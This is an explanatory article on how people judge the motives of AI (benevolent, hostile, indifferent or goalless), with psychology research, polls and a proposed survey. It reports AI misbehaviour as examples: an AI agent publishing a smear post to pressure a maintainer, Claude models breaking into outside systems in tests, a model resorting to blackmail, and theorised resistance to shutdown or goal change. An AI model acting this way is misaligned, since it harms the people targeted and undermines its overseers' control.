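# What predicts whether people expect AI to have goals hostile or indifferent to humans

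## What it means to expect AI to be hostile or indifferent

*Expected motive* is what a person thinks an AI's goals toward humans are or will be. A person may expect an AI to be benevolent, with the goal of promoting human welfare. A hostile AI would aim to harm or dominate humans as an end. An indifferent AI would give human welfare no weight, so any harm it did would be a side effect or a means to something else. Some people expect an AI to have no goals because they regard it as a tool. Psychologists and pollsters have long measured related beliefs, such as how dangerous people think AI is (*perceived threat*) or whether they think it can feel. They have asked about motive much less often, and someone who calls AI dangerous in a survey could hold any of these four expectations.

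### One incident, four motives

In early 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. The project had set that task aside for human newcomers. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent, called MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post that attacked his reputation and tried to shame him into accepting the code. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. He also thought it entirely possible that a human had prompted the attack. Nobody had claimed ownership of the agent when he wrote, but an operator later came forward.

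Readers disagreed about what goals the agent had, if any. Shambaugh sketched one way it could have acted without human prompting. OpenClaw, the software behind the agent, comes with a file of standing instructions that include "be genuinely helpful" and "have opinions", and an agent set up to improve open-source code might have treated the rejection as an attack on its purpose of being helpful. On that reading, its goals were benevolent but its judgement was terrible. A commenter under the post gave an account that fits indifference better. Shambaugh had refused the code because its author was not a real person, and the agent used public shaming to try to overcome that obstacle. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* said the bot had "retaliated", which suggests hostility, since someone who retaliates usually wants the other party to suffer. Another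 commenter told Shambaugh that there was "NO ONE THERE". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* referred more cautiously to an "alleged AI agent" and said people were overhyping such agents in general. If the agent had no goals, any motive belonged to whoever ran it.

These comments and headlines show that people come up with all four readings without a researcher suggesting them, but there are too few to show how common each reading is.

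These motives would lead to different actions in different circumstances. If Shambaugh had relented and merged the code an hour before the post went up, an indifferent agent would have dropped the post because it no longer served a purpose, but a hostile agent would have published it anyway. A benevolent agent would also have dropped it. Unlike an indifferent agent, it would have dropped the post even without the merge if someone had convinced it that the post would hurt Shambaugh and help nobody. A reader who sees no goals in the agent can sensibly ask only what its operator would have done. Deliberate harm is poor evidence of hostility, because an agent that cares nothing for people can still plan in detail to harm them if it gains something by doing so.

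### Warnings of indifference, stories of malice

Researchers who warn about advanced AI mostly worry that it will be indifferent to humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the idea that overworked AIs will turn vengeful, which in their view assumes humanlike emotions without argument. They also reject the idea that an AI would wipe out humanity because it misunderstood an order, since they think a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the worry is that an AI "won't care what we want, not that it won't know". Similar language now appears in reports on real incidents. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic, which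 makes them, named "recklessness" as one of two recurring problems and defined it as willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

Popular stories mostly depict hostility rather than indifference. The psychologist Iris Berent lists the golem, Frankenstein's creature, the *Terminator* films and *The Matrix*, in which human creations rise against people. In *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, Berent attributes this pattern to intuitive psychology. On her account, people expect objects to move only when pushed and minds to move themselves. A thinking artefact violates this division, and people resolve their discomfort by granting it a mind of its own, then project their fear onto it and see it as menacing. Her article is an opinion piece that cites extensive testing for the intuitive split between mind and matter, but none for the last step, from fear to perceived rebellion.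 The stories may even have affected AI itself. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes one of its models resorted to blackmail because it had trained on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, stories of malicious AI are common enough in written culture to influence a model's behaviour, and an AI could behave like a film villain.

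The difference matters in practice because people who mistake a warning about indifference for one about hatred may wrongly dismiss it. "Machines can't hate" is a fair reply to someone who expects AI to hate people, but not to someone who expects it to treat people as obstacles or raw material.

### Misalignment, orthogonality and instrumental convergence

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its makers or users want it to pursue, whatever the AI's motive. Anthropic's researchers describe a misaligned agent as one that "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", and their examples include an agent that protects another AI model, which need not involve ill will toward anybody. For the same reason, the term is hard to apply to the matplotlib agent. If its operator asked for the attack, the agent did what its user wanted, and it was misaligned only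 if its makers wanted something else.

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a very intelligent agent could be excellent at getting what it wants and still want something absurd. Stuart Armstrong, who defends a narrower version in *General purpose intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent. Armstrong claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is feasibly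 simple and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Both versions concern what is possible, and neither gives a probability that a real AI will be indifferent. Bostrom's own examples of possible designs include a superintelligence that values human welfare. Whether intelligence tends to bring moral motivation with it in practice is a separate dispute.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals. Bostrom names five: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. The usual illustration, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal and turn first the earth and then growing portions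 of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky's summary, which the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced in a blog exchange, is that such a machine does not hate you, but you are made of atoms it can use. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found most of the accompanying statements of orthogonality too full of jargon to accept or reject. Since an economics professor interested in the subject had that trouble, survey questions in the same vocabulary will not work on the general public.

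Instrumental convergence also makes it hard to infer an AI's motives from its behaviour. An AI might resist being switched off because it hates its operators, because it can reach its goal only while running, or because it wants to go on helping people, and the resistance would look the same in each case. Even Bostrom, who warns against attributing human passions to machines, writes that the behaviour of an AI built to calculate decimals of pi could "take a sinister turn".

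### How people perceive minds

*Mind perception* is the judgment that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Most later work starts from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), an online study of how people judged 13 characters, among them a frog, a fetus, adults, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. For each survey, participants chose one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and judged which character had more of it in each of 78 pairs. Altogether, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions behind many ratings that rise and fall together.

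They found two dimensions. *Experience*, the perceived capacity to feel, accounted for 88% of the variance and covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and desire. *Agency*, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act, accounted for 8% and covered seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience. According to Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, they rated the robot, Kismet, between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child in agency, and about the same as a dead person in experience. Kismet's description may have raised its ratings a little, since respondents read that it was "sociable" and answered people with gaze, facial expression and babbling.

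Gray and her co-authors also related the dimensions to moral judgments. Across the 13 characters, how much punishment respondents thought a character would deserve for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. How painful they would find it to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. So people hold a character more responsible when they see more agency in it, and feel worse about harming it when they think it can feel more. One commenter on the matplotlib case called the AI agent a "victim", a word that makes sense only for something that can be wronged.

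None of this measures expected motive, and inferring motive from the two dimensions is risky. The researchers defined morality as "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing". Gray and colleagues report in their supplement that this capacity loaded at 0.93 on agency and 0.35 on experience (a loading is the correlation between a capacity and a dimension). The definition combines *moral competence*, the ability to understand what people judge right or wrong, with *moral motivation*, which is caring about acting well. Someone who expected an indifferent superintelligence, with moral competence but no moral motivation, could not express that belief on this scale. High agency with little experience also does not have to look cold. Respondents rated God that way after reading a description that said many believers see God as a source of love.

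Other psychologists dispute the two dimensions. In an abstract reprinted by Bownds (2017), Kara Weisman and colleagues argue from four large studies that agency and experience may describe how people sort beings, such as dogs, robots and God, while people divide mental life itself into body, heart and mind. How people sort beings is more useful for understanding what motives they expect AI to have, though researchers could look to a separate "heart" dimension for the belief that AI can think but not care.

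Measured perceptions of AI have also changed since Kismet. Ladak and co-authors had 975 US participants rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, had the highest agency score of the AI systems, about the same as a chicken's. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Cicero scored relatively low on moral responsibility, however, while a self-driving Tesla scored about as high as a chimpanzee, so people do not judge responsibility by planning ability alone. The 2007 and 2025 figures come from different methods, so the gap between a child and a chicken is not evidence of a trend.

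### The intentional stance and anthropomorphism

Mind perception research describes which mental capacities people attribute to an AI, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested why people would talk about its goals at all. Beginning in the early 1970s, Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. A person taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to its parts. A person taking the design stance assumes that it will work as its designer intended, as people do with alarm clocks. A person taking the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. Nobody can follow the electronics during a game, so an opponent predicts the computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and can see good moves.

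Describing a machine as having goals doesn't require believing that it has feelings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, behaved as though it wanted to win, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that it had no passion for chess. Kasparov had found it hard to separate the machine's behavior from human feeling. In 1989 he called the idea of losing to a machine ridiculous, and after Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in 1996, he described the move as wonderful and "extremely human".

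*Anthropomorphism* goes beyond useful prediction by attributing human characteristics, such as motives or emotions, to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors to explain why people do this more at some times than at others.

The first is accessible knowledge about humans. People know far more about human minds than about any other kind, and they apply that knowledge to other things when it seems relevant. Eyes or a voice on an object can be enough to prompt this, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, a profile of Epley's research. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of pulp magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether an insect would.

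A second factor is the need to predict and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a chapter by Adam Waytz, takes the term from the psychologist Robert White, who used it in 1959 for the desire to deal effectively with the environment. Unpredictable behavior frustrates this need, and people can quickly explain the behavior by assuming a human motive. The last factor is the need for company. Epley and colleagues expect people who lack social connection to see humanlike qualities in nonhuman things.

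### Predictions about expected motive

These authors' work implies predictions about whether people expect kindness, indifference or hatred from AI, though they did not set out to explain this. Some of the predictions need an extra assumption.

Mind perception gives the most direct predictions. People who see little agency in an AI should expect it to have no goals, and this should be a common view of today's AI because current systems score low on agency. People who see agency but no experience should expect an AI that pursues goals without ever being angry, so they should expect it to be either indifferent or benevolent without emotion. People who attribute more experience to an AI should be more likely to expect hostility, because the capacity for rage is part of experience. They should also be more likely to expect affection, and therefore less likely to expect indifference. *Subjective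 Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that loosely fits this prediction. Of 825 US adults, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. Among 582 AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group reached a consensus on whether such systems would behave more morally toward humanity. However, the respondents were judging danger, and they may have been thinking of unpredictability or demands for rights as much as anger.

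The intentional stance implies that the "no goals" view should become rarer as AI systems become more capable and harder to predict without assuming goals. People should then attribute whichever goal makes the AI's behaviour look rational. If a harmful act plainly helps the AI finish a task, the task explains the act and observers should infer indifference. If the harm brings the AI no visible benefit, only a goal of causing harm explains the act, and observers should infer hostility. A researcher could test this by describing the same injury twice and changing only whether it was useful to the AI.

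The three-factor theory is mainly about how much people humanise a thing, so its predictions about whether they expect benevolence, hostility or indifference are weaker. People who use their knowledge of humans to understand an AI should attribute human motives to it, and stories about servants and masters bring to mind loyalty, resentment and revenge. A face, a voice or a name should therefore raise expectations of benevolence and hostility and lower expectations of indifference, though this prediction is uncertain because people also know plenty about human indifference. People should attribute more motives of every kind to an unpredictable AI, especially hostile ones if its unpredictable behaviour was harmful. Lonely people should expect benevolence, if people looking for company hope to find a friend.

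The theories make different predictions about how people see an AI that is very capable but has no feelings. If people judge minds on the two dimensions of mind perception, they can see such an AI as indifferent. But if they attribute human social motives to any mind they recognise, they should find it hard to keep thinking of the AI as indifferent, even when it is plainly described that way, and should come to imagine it as a loyal servant or a rebel. A *vignette experiment*, in which researchers randomly give people different short descriptions and then ask everyone the same questions, could test which theory is right, provided the answer options include "it would not care about us either way".

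### Reading an effect size and a Bayes factor

Experiments of this kind often report the effect size *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. If people who read about an AI with feelings rate its hostility at 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, people who read about one without feelings rate it at 3.6, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* = (4.2 − 3.6) / 1.5 = 0.4. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

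A more concrete way to read *d* is to pick one person at random from each group and see how often the person from the higher group gives the higher rating. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this happens about 56% of the time for a *d* of 0.2, 64% for 0.5 and 71% for 0.8, compared with 50% if the groups don't differ. Even with a large effect, then, the person from the lower group gives the higher rating in more than a quarter of such pairs. The estimate is also uncertain. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a *d* of 0.4 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Nor does *d* show how high the ratings are. In the example, one group is just above the midpoint of the scale and the other just below it, but two groups that both think hostility very unlikely could differ by the same *d*. For expected motive, the percentage of people who choose each of the four answers is often more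 informative than any average.

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. It is the probability of the observed results if the first hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. Suppose ten people read about a talking robot and say whether its motives would be humanlike (kind or hostile) or not. The first hypothesis is that 70% of people would choose a humanlike motive, and the second is that 50% would. If eight of the ten do, the probability of that result is 0.233 under the first hypothesis and 0.044 under the second, which gives a Bayes factor of about 5.3 in favour of the first. If only five do, the Bayes factor is about 2.4 in favour of the second. By a common convention, values between 1 and 3 are weak evidence, 3 to 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

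Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can therefore support the conclusion that a manipulation made no difference. It doesn't by itself give the probability that a hypothesis is true, which also depends on the odds one gave the hypothesis beforehand. Multiplying those odds by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds. With a Bayes factor of 5.3 in its favor, a hypothesis that started at even odds should end at about 84%, and one that started at four to one against should end at about 57%. The Bayes factor also depends on the range of effect sizes that researchers assume under the hypothesis of "an effect". Giving weight to implausibly large effects shifts the result toward no effect, so a report of a Bayes factor should state the assumed range.

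## How to ask people what goals they expect AI to have

No survey published by early December 2026 appears to have asked people directly whether they expect an AI to have benevolent, indifferent or hostile goals, or none at all. A few existing questions come close, and the others mainly show which wordings don't work.

### Harm and extinction in the AIMS survey

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three waves of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, each with a nationally representative sample of US adults. The researchers surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021 and asked 1,169 others the same questions in April and May 2023. A supplementary wave of 1,099 people, from May to July 2023, focused more on safety and extinction.

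Three of the statements began "Robots/AIs may be harmful to". In 2021, 50.7% of people agreed with the version that ended "me personally", 64.5% with "people in the USA" and 69.2% with "future generations of people". By 2023 the figures had risen to 58.7%, 70.4% and 74.7%. People with any of the four expectations about motive could agree with all three statements, including someone who expects a well-meaning AI to give bad medical advice and someone who thinks AI has no goals but expects criminals to use it. The word "may" also makes the statements easy to accept, since people only have to think harm is possible.

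In the supplementary wave, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some people probably agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both beliefs if they expect a government to kill everyone with an AI it fully controls.

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) counted "somewhat agree" as agreement and left out anyone who had no opinion, so the share of all respondents who thought extinction likely was probably below 47.9%. It also averaged the three harm statements into a Perceived Threat index and built a separate AI Risk index from statements about extinction, human control of AI and the importance of AI safety. Believing that humans can control AI lowers a person's AI Risk score, so someone who fears people misusing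 AI that obeys them scores lower than someone who fears AI escaping control, even if both think extinction equally likely.

### How the format changes the answer

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in total. Earlier questions in that poll had mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence and "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people. YouGov then polled 1,000 adult citizens without those prompts and added the option of answering that extinction by AI was impossible. Ten percent chose it, and 46% were again very or somewhat concerned. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, well behind nuclear weapons and world war, which each concerned 66%.

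Naming a cause did matter in the second poll. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were concerned. When it asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned, even though the general question already covered that possibility. A question that names malice as a possible motive would probably lead more people to say they expect hostile AI than one that leaves them to think of motives themselves.

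Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults in the same month and asked about extinction within specific periods. Nine percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. When respondents had to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down, without a list to choose from, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In a 2023 YouGov survey, the British public could choose up to three causes from a list, and about 17% chose AI. The number of answers cannot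 explain the higher figure, because people given the list chose about two causes on average, while almost everyone in the open survey wrote three. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

Results differ again when a survey requires people to estimate a probability. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%. Everyone had to give a number, including people who had never considered the question. Reporting only an average would hide the large group near zero.

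| What people had to do | Where and when | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how likely each of nine causes is to end humanity, with no time limit (YouGov) | US, 2023 | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rate the likelihood within 10 or 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | US, 2023 | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| Pick the one likeliest cause from a list (Rethink Priorities) | US, 2023 | 4% |
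| Pick up to three causes from a list (YouGov) | Britain, 2023 | about 17% |
| Write down three causes (Rethink Priorities) | Britain, 2024 | 9% |
| Give a probability of extinction by 2100 (Rethink Priorities) | US, before the 2024 British survey | median about 15%, commonest answer about 1% |

The countries and dates in the table differ, so question format doesn't account for every gap. But two honest writers could report that 4% or 44% of Americans "see AI as an extinction threat" in the same month. Any figure for how many people expect hostile AI would be just as sensitive to question format.

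### What the polls of 2026 asked

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 2,140 US adults, conducted from September 24 to 28 by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 27% found the pace about right and 8% too slow. People might want human control because they expect AI to rebel, because they expect it to harm people while pursuing some other goal, or because they see it as a machine that needs an operator.

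Other polls asked about the risk of AI ending humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About two-thirds of respondents in another US poll that September saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share concerned about this outcome rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Liberals may have come to expect worse motives from AI, or they may have lost faith in the people who build it, and the question doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

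### Questions that come close to motive

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. This question is an improvement because it separates people who fear misuse from people who fear AI itself. But it doesn't show whether the 33% expect AI to be hostile or indifferent, since an agent that kills people out of hatred and one that kills them to free up land would both count as autonomous.

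CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models "will act on their own to harm people". Read literally, "to harm" makes harm the AI's purpose, which would mean hostility. But many people would surely read it as "and harm people", so the result isn't evidence that most Americans expect malice. "Take over the world" is also ambiguous, because an AI could want power for its own sake or as a means to something else. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 402 US residents about that phrase in June 2023, and most disagreed that they worried about it (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*).

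Some surveys ask whether people expect AI to act well, rather than whether they expect hostility or indifference. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Such confidence suggests that a person expects benevolence, or at least good results, but a lack of confidence could reflect any other expected motive or just doubts about AI's competence. California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence* has a more promising item, on whether advanced AI will develop objectives that humans did not specify. Seventy-six percent agreed, but they were the outlet's own readers, so the result can't be generalized to the wider public. The item also doesn't ask what those objectives would be.

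The supplementary AIMS wave comes closest to a direct measure. Respondents rated current large language models from 0 to 100 on a list of capacities. The average was 51.4 for being friendly with humans, 45.7 for maintaining human-safe goals, 44.1 for seeking power, 42.8 for having their own motivations and 41.6 for deciding their own goals. Someone who answers zero on the last two presumably expects no independent goals. The other ratings are harder to interpret, since a low friendliness rating could describe a hostile AI, an indifferent one or a tool. A high rating for seeking power is compatible with almost any goal, because power is useful for achieving most goals (instrumental convergence).

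Pauketat and colleagues ran a factor analysis on these ratings. Seeking power, having motivations and deciding goals formed a group they called self-direction. Friendliness and human-safe goals fell into another group, along with being rational and thinking analytically. A questionnaire therefore has to ask both whether a model sets its own goals and whether it is friendly, because one answer doesn't determine the other. Understanding human values and upholding them fell into the same group, and their average ratings were almost equal, at 41.7 and 42.2. Few respondents seem to have expected the models of 2023 to understand human values without upholding them, as an indifferent superintelligence would, though they might expect it of a future AI.

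In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked Americans about the motives of AI companies and developers, with a separate yes-or-no question for each purpose they might have in encouraging AI's use. Seventy-eight percent said yes to giving themselves more power, 78% to replacing human workers, and 71% to making scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must therefore have said yes to both power and scientific and medical advances. CBS would have missed these mixed views if it had made people choose one purpose. People may have equally mixed expectations about AI itself, so a questionnaire about its motives should let them rate each motive separately.

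### What people write when nobody gives them options

Open-ended questions show what comes to mind when people aren't given a list of answers to choose from. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). They used software to group the 11,790 usable metaphors by meaning, then merged these by hand into 20 named groups. The largest were tools and brains (10% each), followed by search engines (9%), assistants and robots (8% each) and computers (7%). Friends made up 2%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%.

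The researchers did not sort these groups by motive, but a rough sorting is possible. Tools, search engines, computers, libraries and mirrors, which have no goals, make up about 35% of the metaphors. Assistants, teachers and friends, who are normally on one's side, make up another 13%. Few of the metaphors are openly hostile. People who compared AI to a thief mostly meant that it copies people's work, though the robot group includes some references to the *Terminator*. A few answers come close to indifference, such as one that compared AI to a deity with vast knowledge but no empathy or morality. These proportions probably understate how many people think AI has goals, because the researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*, not for what it wants.

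Cheng and colleagues also scored the metaphors for warmth, using a language model to measure whether each was closer in meaning to a list of warm words or a list of cold ones. Most scored as warm, and average warmth rose by 41% over the period. These scores don't measure whether people expect AI to be benevolent. A comparison to a dog that is gentle and loving but might suddenly bite scored as warm, while a comparison to a copy machine scored as cold. The cold metaphors include many objects with no goals, along with anything that might be indifferent or hostile.

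People's reasons for *not* fearing AI are just as informative. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey of 1,101 Americans, of whom 342 disagreed with the statement and explained why. Two researchers sorted the explanations into themes, and an explanation could fit more than one. The most common theme, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Other themes included that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%), that it was not a threat yet (21.6%) and that humans would keep control (8.8%). Five percent, or about 17 people, wrote that AI could not do such harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough.

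That last group is small. One member thought AI had no reason to take over because it doesn't feel "actual emotion". Someone else, whose main objection was that AI has no body, could not see "why AI would want us to be extinct". Both assumed that a dangerous AI would need a feeling or a wish directed against people. They had ruled out hostile AI and apparently had not considered indifferent AI. Several people who trusted in human control said that AI does only what people program it to do, which is close to expecting AI to have no goals.

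The share of people who reason this way could be well above 5%, because the researchers counted only the reasons people wrote down. Someone who thinks machines can't want anything but wrote about climate change instead was not counted. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may have come up with their stated reasons afterwards to justify their answers, and it did not weight the sample to match the population. Nobody sorted the comments of people who *agreed* with the statement, where expectations of malice or indifference would be most likely to appear.

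Americans who consider AI unsafe mostly give reasons other than its motives. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of over 10,000 people, the main reasons were inaccurate information, malicious use by people, and too little control and regulation.

### Three people with the same threat score

Suppose three respondents, Ruth, Tomas and Mei, answer the three AIMS harm statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Ruth believes advanced AI will come to hate people and want to rule them. Tomas believes it will pursue some goal of its own and ruin the planet in the process, without caring about anyone. Mei regards AI as a tool and fears terrorists will use it to make a virus. All three somewhat agree that AI may harm them personally (4), agree that it may harm people in the USA (5) and strongly agree that it may harm future generations (6). Each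 has a threat score of (4 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 5.

A researcher who saw only these scores would miss that Ruth, Tomas and Mei believe different things. Proof that machines can't feel hatred would reassure only Ruth. Strict checks on who may use AI would help with Mei's fear but do little about the others' fears. The Quinnipiac choice between humans and autonomous agents would distinguish Mei from Ruth and Tomas, who would both give the same answer.

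A survey can use four statements to distinguish between these expectations. The introduction might be: "Think of the most advanced AI that you expect to exist 20 years from now. How much do you agree or disagree with each statement?" People answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with "don't know" as a separate option.

1. The AI would be a tool and would not have any aims.
2. The AI would try to make people's lives go well, even if nobody had asked it to.
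3. What happened to people would not matter to the AI one way or the other.
4. The AI would want to harm people or rule over them, even if it gained nothing else by it.

| Statement | Ruth (malice) | Tomas (indifference) | Mei (misuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool without aims | disagrees | disagrees | agrees |
| 2. Tries to make lives go well | disagrees | disagrees | disagrees |
| 3. People would not matter to it | disagrees | agrees | agrees |
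| 4. Wants to harm or rule people | agrees | disagrees | disagrees |
| AIMS threat score | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Agreeing with statement 3 doesn't by itself show that someone expects AI to have indifferent goals. Mei also agrees with it, because she sees AI as a tool like a hammer, to which nothing matters. Tomas is the one who agrees with 3 but rejects 1, so the researcher needs to look at each person's whole pattern of answers. Averaging the four ratings would again hide these differences. Statement 2 doesn't distinguish these three people, but it identifies anyone who fears that a kind AI will do harm through bad judgement, and that person could also have a threat score of 5.

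Statement 1 deliberately leaves out "of its own". Bostrom's paperclip maker got its goal from people, so someone who fears such a machine might agree that it has no aims of its own. In statement 4, the words "even if it gained nothing else by it" rule out harm or power sought only as a means to an end.

### Faults to check for

These four statements are untested. One risk is that some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, so they would agree both that the AI has no aims and that it wants to rule. Researchers can look for contradictory answers like these. They can also give a random half of the sample a version with four options to choose from and see whether the groups differ.

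Definitions in a survey can be as leading as its questions. The AIMS survey began by telling respondents that robots and AIs are "intelligent entities built by humans", which sounds more like a description of beings than of tools. Rethink Priorities points to a Monmouth University poll from January 2023 that described AI as computers that can "think for themselves". Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll three months later. Monmouth's description may have made people imagine hostile machines, though the Rethink Priorities poll also had more answer options for degrees of good and harm.

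"Don't know" answers can change a result substantially. When Anthis and colleagues asked in 2023 whether any existing AI was sentient, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. Excluding the unsure would raise the "yes" share to 31%. It also matters whether people can choose "not sure". In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's figure seven months later, but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure. "About right" and "too slowly" together made up 21% of answers in Pew's survey and 35% in AP-NORC's, so people without a firm view may tend to pick the middle option when they can't choose "not sure". Many people have never thought about an AI's motives, so a survey on the subject should offer "don't know" and report what share of all respondents chose it.

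Naming a possibility makes it easier to imagine, so an open question should come before the four statements, and the statements should appear in random order. The open question could be "If a very advanced AI harmed people, why do you think it would do so?" This wording presupposes harm, so the answers don't measure how many people expect it.

Finally, a researcher should interview a few dozen people using the statements and ask them to explain each answer. Answers to statement 3 are the most likely to be misinterpreted. If someone agrees with it and explains that a computer is only a computer, they probably expect AI to have no goals, whatever they answered to statement 1. If they explain that an AI would flatten a town to build a power plant, they expect indifference.

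## How to find out which people expect a threat

Surveys haven't asked directly what motives people expect AI to have, so no published study appears to show which people expect hostile AI and which expect indifferent AI. Nor does anyone appear to have used regression to test whether people who attribute more of a mind to AI are more afraid of an AI takeover, holding other measured traits constant. Curșeu and Radu (2026) note in *Beyond the Machine* that existing theories offer little guidance on how AI's human-like features turn into perceived threats. Existing studies relate people's traits to perceived threat, general attitudes toward AI and beliefs about AI minds. Their results give some hints about expected motive, but most of the correlations are small and some are in the opposite direction from what one might guess.

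### Measuring the tendency to anthropomorphise

Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley published the usual questionnaire for measuring anthropomorphism in 2010. Respondents rate how much animals, natural things and machines have a mind of their own, free will, intentions, consciousness and emotions. They answer 15 questions, such as "To what extent does a tree have a mind of its own?", on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much).

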